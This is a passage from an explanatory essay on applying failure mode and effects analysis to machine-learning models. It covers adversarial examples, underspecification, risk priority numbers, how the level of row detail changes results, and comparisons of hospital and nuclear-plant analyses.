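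D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, a network learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they considered cancerous. The marks reflected what the doctors knew, perhaps including things the photograph didn't show, so the most accurate network on such photographs would have to use them.

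A team can investigate the cause of a weakness by retraining the network several times with different seeds and comparing the results. If every copy has the same weakness, the cause probably lies in the data, the objective or the architecture. If only some copies have it, the training process can produce networks with or without the weakness, and the team can choose a better copy or add a requirement.

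The medical evidence in the same study is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a camera not used in training than on the standard test. For skin conditions, the copies differed more within some skin types, but chance could explain most of this variation, and D'Amour and colleagues present the results as exploratory.

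In FMEA terms, underspecification is a failure mode of the training process, whose function is to produce a model that works under the required conditions. "Misreads pixelated signs" is a failure mode of one network, and the occurrence rating for that mode may no longer be valid after retraining, even if the team changes only the seed.

### Tracing errors inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior from its weights and internal values. They look for features, patterns in those values that represent something recognizable, and circuits, parts of the network that together carry out a recognizable procedure. If they could trace an error to a faulty circuit, an analyst could record that circuit as the error's internal cause.

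So far, circuits explain a model's correct behavior better than its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines how well circuits extracted from language models account for the models' natural errors. Circuits identified by hand, and those from most of the automated methods, often preserved most of the correct behavior but did not adequately account for the errors. A team that understands how a model adds numbers correctly may therefore still not know why it sometimes makes mistakes.

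*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) adds that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and cites the criticism that few findings have led to better performance. Researchers are also looking for the internal causes of hallucinations. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) argues that many remedies reduce the symptoms without changing the mechanism that causes them, because they work only on inputs and outputs.

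Research on superposition has made more progress with one kind of error. A network often represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features have to overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which chooses between 1,000 classes on the basis of 512 numbers. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, the network's reading for feature j is

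aⱼ + Σ (over all other features i) aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from other features. Suppose each of the other features overlaps with "stop sign" by 0.1. If two of them are active at a strength of 0.5, they add 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the reading, which hardly matters. An attacker who activates 20 of them at the same strength adds 1.0, as much as a real stop sign at full strength. Natural images rarely activate so many of these features together.

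*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this explanation with three experiments on small artificial models and ResNet-18. It concludes that superposition is a cause, and possibly the main cause, of adversarial examples, which are inputs that attackers design to make a model wrong. This is good evidence about a type of error, but it doesn't explain why a particular detector missed a particular stop sign.

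### Features or defects

Even a well-understood cause may not be a defect. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models are vulnerable to attack because they use patterns that really do help them classify images. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. They take a photograph, for example of a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
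2. They change the photograph very slightly, so that a trained network answers "cat". People still see a dog.
3. They label the changed photograph "cat" and repeat the process for the whole training set.
4. They train a new network on these images alone and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the training labels look wrong. The new network was nevertheless right on 63.3 percent of the ordinary photographs in CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. In a second version, all images of a class had the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible shapes would get ordinary photographs wrong. The network trained on this version was still right on 43.7 percent of them, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original images. The small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs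 of the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. For two classes, with the correct answer y equal to +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the answer on average:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards usefulness but not robustness. On this view, the network has met its training objective, and the attack succeeds because people judge the similarity of images differently.

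Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the features are predictive but denies that this settles whether a model should use them. They might be artifacts, which carry information but partly result from the method of observation. A viewer can infer from a lens flare where the light was, but the flare's shape depends on the lens, and a viewer who took it for an object in the scene would be mistaken. Whether something is an artifact can also depend on the purpose. The director of a *Star Trek* film wanted its hundreds of flares, so Buckner doesn't count them as artifacts.

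The two positions are closer than they first appear, since both reject the idea that the network has merely memorized noise and neither claims that predictive value makes a feature safe to use. Buckner mainly asks for further tests. If very different learning methods find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. The evidence is stronger still if changing the feature in the world changes the outcome, as when scientists use it to control how a protein folds.

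Ilyas and colleagues conceded that some adversarial examples might not come from features of the data, and newer evidence suggests that both kinds exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network and tested the altered images on four others that differed only in their random seeds. If the other networks also changed their classification, the attack had probably used a feature of the data. If their outputs barely changed, the attack had exploited what Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to one set of weights. Very small changes to the images often exploited bugs, while most larger changes used features.

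The researchers also applied small rotations, shifts and color changes to the images, like those used in training. The network kept its wrong answer on about 95 percent of the images from an ordinary attack, but returned to the correct answer on about 86 percent of those designed not to fool the other networks. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of image lie on a continuum. Their measure may not work for networks that vary a lot between training runs.

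An FMEA team can write the row without settling the philosophical question. If a few stickers make a sign reader report "yield" for a stop sign, the reader has failed, because the car needed to stop. The answer does matter for the cause column and the repair. If the stickers exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights, a second network trained from a different seed may well read the sign correctly. If they exploit a feature of the training data, the second network will probably make the same mistake, and the developers will have to change the data or the objective.

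## How the level of detail changes the analysis

A team that defines failure modes by output error, input region or cause also has to decide how finely to divide them. This choice can change which failures the team works on, even when the model and its errors stay the same.

Suppose a team tests a sign detector on 100,000 signs and it misses 500, or 0.5 percent. Of these signs, 2,000 appear at night in rain, and the detector misses 200 of those. The team acts on any worksheet row with a rate above 0.1 percent.

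### One row, two rows or ten

If the worksheet has a single row, "misses a sign", its rate is five times the limit and the team has to act. But the row doesn't show that 40 percent of the misses come from 2 percent of the signs.

With two rows, the team can calculate the rate in two ways:

| Condition | Signs | Missed | Rate within the condition | Share of all signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night and rain | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 0.2% |
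| All other conditions | 98,000 | 300 | 0.31% | 0.3% |

The two rates rank the rows in opposite order. The night-rain row has a miss rate more than 30 times the other row's within its condition, but its misses are a smaller share of all signs. Both rates are correct. Someone about to drive on a rainy night needs the rate within the condition, while a carmaker that wants to know how many signs its cars will miss in a year needs the share of all signs. Multiplying the rate within a condition by the condition's share of signs gives the overall rate, so a 10 percent miss rate on 2 percent of signs is 0.2 percent of all signs. But a worksheet has only one occurrence rating per row, so two analysts can base it on different rates without noticing.

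The rate within the condition better shows where improvement is possible. If the developers made the detector as good on rainy nights as it is elsewhere, it would miss about 6 of those 2,000 signs instead of 200, and the total would drop from 500 to 306. To get the same reduction elsewhere, they would have to eliminate about two-thirds of the 300 misses scattered over 98,000 signs.

Now suppose the team divides the misses by type of sign instead. There are ten types, all equally common, and the detector misses 50 signs of each. The misses in each row make up 0.05 percent of all signs, which is half the limit, so no row requires action even though the detector still misses 500 signs. Five equal rows would have been enough to bring every row down to the limit. A team can do this without meaning to deceive, because a longer worksheet looks more thorough.

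Using the rate within each type would avoid this problem, since 50 misses in 10,000 signs is still 0.5 percent. But it exaggerates the importance of rare conditions. If the test included four signs in a sandstorm and the detector missed two, the sandstorm row would top the list with a rate of 50 percent, although it accounts for only 2 of the 500 misses.

### Splitting and the risk priority number

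The risk priority number (RPN), the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings, makes the problem worse. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from 1, for rates below 0.01 percent, to 10, for rates above 5 percent. Suppose the sign team uses a scale with the same endpoints, where rating 2 starts at 0.01 percent, 3 at 0.03, 4 at 0.06, 5 at 0.12, 6 at 0.25, 7 at 0.5, 8 at 1 and 9 at 2.5. The team gives every row an 8 for severity and a 5 for detection, so the RPN is 40 times the occurrence rating.

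| Worksheet | Occurrence ratings | Highest RPN | Sum of RPNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 7 | 280 | 280 |
| Two rows, share of all signs | 5 and 6 | 240 | 440 |
| Two rows, rate within the condition | 10 and 6 | 400 | 640 |
| Ten rows, share of all signs | 3 in each row | 120 | 1,200 |

The detector is the same in every worksheet. If the team acts on every RPN above 150, it acts on all the misses in the first three worksheets and on none in the last. If it adds up the RPNs instead, the last worksheet looks the worst because it has the highest total.

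This happens because the rating is not proportional to the rate. When the team divides a row into ten equal parts, each part has a tenth of the rate, but the rating only drops from 7 to 3. An estimate of expected harm doesn't have this problem. If every missed sign does the same harm h, the total is 500h with one row and 10 × 50h = 500h with ten.

Published criticism of the RPN concentrates on other defects. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, summarize four objections from Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*:

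- Most numbers between 1 and 1,000 cannot occur. There are only 120 possible RPNs, and the highest one below 1,000 is 900.
- Ties are common. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways.
- A change of one point in a rating can have a large or a small effect, depending on the other two ratings.
- Comparing RPNs generally requires some measure of cost, to establish how much a point of severity is worth in points of occurrence or detection.

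The third of these has a consequence for splitting rows, though none of them is about splitting. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, one row has ratings of 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, and another has 3, 8 and 8. Both have an RPN of 192. Suppose a team splits each row in two, and each half gets an occurrence rating one point lower than the original. Each half of the severe row then has an RPN of 128 and each half of the mild row has 168, so the severe failure ranks below the mild one.

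Shebl and colleagues also make the more basic objection that the ratings are ranks, which explains the whole problem. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings has no defined meaning. Neither does adding the RPNs of several rows.

### One faulty prediction with three causes

Merging rows distorts the numbers too. Mercolli and colleagues analyze a hospital process in which a model marks organs or possible tumors on scans and a doctor interprets the result. They reduce everything that can go wrong inside the model to one failure mode, "faulty model prediction", with three causes:

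| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

If a team merged these lines into one, it could use the worst rating in each column, which gives 240, or the average, which gives 56. With the average, the most serious problem in the table would rank below many trivial ones.

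It therefore makes sense to keep the causes separate, and they also need different safeguards. Staff will almost certainly notice a broken computer but may not notice that a working model has missed a tumor. Mercolli and colleagues give the hardware failure a severity of 5 because it may delay treatment, and the non-robust model an 8 because it may lead to the wrong treatment. These effects come from two different output errors, "gives no result" and "misses a tumor". The worksheet lists both errors under one name, so readers have to work out from the cause what the model did wrong.

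The faulty output appears again in the worksheet for the next step, as one cause of a faulty interpretation by the doctor, with an occurrence rating of 6. On the sign team's scale, the rates for ratings of 1, 3 and 2 add up to at most 0.1 percent, which is a 4. Including the faulty data transfers that Mercolli and colleagues list separately would raise the total to at most a 5. They warn that their ratings are only illustrative, but a team with real data should check that a failure has the same frequency at both levels.

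### Rows with too little data

Finer rows also contain fewer test cases. If the detector misses none of 50 signs in one condition, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on its miss rate in that condition at about 6 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 signs without a miss, so the team's 100,000 signs can cover at most 33 such rows, even if the detector is perfect.

Small rows can also look bad by chance. Suppose the team divides the 2,000 night-rain signs into 40 groups of 50, by type of sign and distance, and the detector's true miss rate is 10 percent in every group. It will miss an average of 5 signs per group, but in a typical test the best group will have about 1 miss and the worst about 10, so the measured miss rates will range from about 2 to 20 percent.

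The team can be fairly confident that a small row contributes little to the total, even without knowing how the detector performs on it. If only 50 of the 100,000 signs appeared in snow at dawn and the detector missed every one, the misses would be 0.05 percent of all signs. But if the cars later drive in snowier places, the row may become important, and the team will have almost no evidence about it.

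### Two teams analyze the same hospital process

People who analyze the same process may not choose the same level of detail, or even the same failures. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested this in an English hospital trust. Two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, analyzed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams had the same facilitators, ground rules and rating scales, and both analyzed the process between the same first and last steps. Each team met four times for 90 minutes.

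The two teams drew similar maps of the process, one with 8 main steps and the other with 10, and each team listed 50 failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this as 17 percent of the combined total of 100, which understates the overlap because each shared failure takes up at least one row on each list. The 17 shared failures account for 37 of the 100 rows, leaving 63 with no counterpart on the other list.

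Counting the matches was itself difficult because the teams had used different levels of detail. Two of the matches illustrate this:

| Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|
| Cannot find a doctor to write the prescription (96) | Doctor fails to write it when choosing the drug by judgment (80), by protocol (80) or by lab results (80) |
| Gives the dose at the wrong rate (100), gives it by the wrong route (100) | Fails to give the drug correctly (576) |

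The numbers in parentheses are RPNs. In the first match, Team 1's failure ranks higher in a row-by-row comparison, but Team 2's total is 2.5 times as high. Both comparisons use the ratings as the teams gave them.

However, differences in detail don't explain most of the disagreement. Both lists had 50 rows, yet Team 1's RPNs added up to 3,589 and Team 2's to 11,585. None of the shared failures had the same RPN on both lists, and no failure was in both teams' top five. If the hospital had acted on every failure with an RPN of at least 168, it would have addressed 3 of Team 1's failures and 34 of Team 2's. With a cut-off of 200, it would have addressed none of Team 1's.

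The teams' membership may partly explain the difference. Team 1, which included a laboratory manager, made laboratory analysis a separate step, while Team 2, which had four pharmacists, included two pharmacy reviews. Two teams are too few to show how much FMEA teams usually differ, but these two had more in common than most teams that work independently.

A shared list of failure types might help teams divide a process in the same way. Campean and colleagues added "early function" to the car industry's list partly for this reason. A shared list would not have fixed the ratings, which Shebl's teams had to estimate mostly from experience.

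The teams had little data to use. When Shebl and colleagues searched the trust's incident database, they found 22 relevant reports from three years. Thirteen were of kinds the teams had listed, so most rows had no recorded incident. One team expected a particular failure every three or four days, but the person who had reported a similar incident called it "rare". Staff probably don't report every incident, so the database isn't a reliable measure of frequency either.

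The other nine reports are more worrying. Seven were about doses that patients never received. This was the most common kind of report, and neither team had listed the failure. A coarser row, such as "patient does not get the antibiotic when needed", would have included these cases without anyone having to think of them specifically. Similarly, the entry "does not detect a large animal on the road" covers species that a list might leave out.

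### Five levels in a nuclear plant

Engineers who analyze the computers that shut down nuclear reactors have worked on this problem for longer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015) divides such a protection system into five levels:

1. The whole protection system.
2. Its divisions, which are physically separate and back each other up.
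3. The units in each division, such as the one that collects measurements.
4. The modules in each unit, such as a circuit board or an operating system.
5. Basic components, such as a memory chip.

On the top three levels, the taxonomy describes only what the system fails to do and makes no significant distinction between hardware and software. That distinction appears on the lower two levels.

Twelve organizations contributed lists of failure modes to the project. For hardware, all twelve had a list for the system or its divisions, but only four had one for basic components. The contributors who went into the most detail defined failure modes in different ways. Some used functional failure modes, such as "failure to actuate", which give the effect but not the cause. Others used structural ones, such as "amplifier adjustment too low", which include the cause but leave the effect to be worked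 out. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says that the best level of detail for modeling is an open issue.

It does set criteria for a good taxonomy. For example, each failure should belong to only one class on a given level, and people should be able to collect data on it, now or in the future. The lowest level must also be detailed enough to reveal dependencies. If an analyst looks only at the divisions, a plant with four of them seems to have four independent protections. In the taxonomy's example system, however, the processing units in all four divisions run the same operating system, so one software fault could disable them all.

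### Six models of the same plant

More detail does not always change the result. For the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024), six organizations each modeled the same imaginary plant and estimated how often losing its main water supply would lead to core damage. Their models differed greatly in the number of basic events, the individual failures to which an analyst assigns a probability.

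| Organization | Basic events | Core damage per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 6.33 |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 6.32 |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 6.68 |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 6.28 |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 7.78 |
| ÚJV (Czechia) | 5,857 | 7.30 |

The highest result is only 1.24 times the lowest. This ratio overstates the agreement, because 5.08 of each total comes from mechanical failures that all six models treated the same way. The rest, from the digital systems, ranges from 1.20 to 2.70, a factor of 2.25. The two most detailed models gave the two highest results, but the third most detailed gave the lowest, which was close to the result from the model with 64 events. The report concludes that the level of detail does not explain the differences.

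The small models worked because their builders calculated the probability of each merged event from its parts. EDF combined failures that had the same overall consequence, partly to prevent "dilution" of the results by very specific events. The ten sign types, whose rows all fell below the limit, carried the same danger. VTT also merged failures with the same impact, then multiplied their probabilities by 1.1 to allow for smaller combinations it had left out.

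Even the largest models had to be simplified, and none of the six included every way the plant's input modules can fail together. The plant has 16 identical modules, so two or more of them can fail together in 65,519 ways.

The nuclear analysts agreed much more closely partly because they worked from the same failure data and held several rounds of discussion to agree on how the plant behaved, not only because they used probabilities. Shebl's hospital teams had to identify the failures and estimate their frequency themselves. A team analyzing a trained model is usually in a position more like the hospital teams', so it can't expect to match the nuclear analysts' agreement just by replacing ratings with probabilities.

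### Rules for choosing a level

Three rules avoid most of these problems:

1. Split a row only where the effect, the control or the owner differs. A control is anything that prevents, detects or contains the failure, and the owner is whoever has to fix it.
2. Keep the output error, the condition and the cause in separate columns.
3. Report the total for each effect as well as the parts, and compare the total with the limit.

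By the first rule, the sign team should separate rainy nights from other conditions. A miss has the same effect in either case, but a rain sensor and a clock can tell the car when to slow down or hand over to the driver, which wouldn't help with the other 300 misses. The team should not give each of the ten types of sign its own row, because missing a limit of 60 and missing a limit of 70 have similar effects and the same people would fix both. But stop and yield signs need their own row, because a car that misses one may drive into crossing traffic.

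Suppose the night-rain signs, and the misses in each condition, are spread evenly over the ten types. The worksheet then has four rows:

| Output error | Condition | Suspected cause | Missed | Rate within the condition | Share of all signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a stop or yield sign | Night and rain | Few such training images | 40 | 10% | 0.04% |
| Misses a stop or yield sign | All others | Unknown | 60 | 0.31% | 0.06% |
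| Misses another sign | Night and rain | Few such training images | 160 | 10% | 0.16% |
| Misses another sign | All others | Unknown | 240 | 0.31% | 0.24% |

This worksheet counts each miss only once, unlike a list that mixes errors, conditions and causes. The cause column also shows that collecting more images of rainy nights might improve two rows at once.

The third rule matters most for the stop and yield signs. Because missing one is dangerous, the team might set a stricter limit of 0.08 percent for them. Neither of their two rows exceeds that limit, but together they total 0.1 percent, so the team has to act. The rows for the other signs total 0.4 percent, four times the ordinary limit. Dividing the rows further would not change either total.

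The rules also give reasonable results for the hospital. Team 2's three rows for an unwritten prescription have the same effect and probably the same owner, so they should be one row. Team 1 was right to separate the wrong rate from the wrong route, because the pumps both teams recommended for intravenous drugs can control how fast a drug flows but can't detect whether it is going into the right part of the body.

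A team can't apply the first rule to differences it hasn't found yet. It had no reason to give rainy nights a separate row until someone noticed that the detector did badly on them. The team therefore has to search the test results in much more detail than it uses in the worksheet, then merge the regions that need the same treatment. It has to repeat this when the product changes. If a new camera makes the detector as good on rainy nights as in other conditions, the night-rain rows no longer need a separate control, so the team can merge them with the others.
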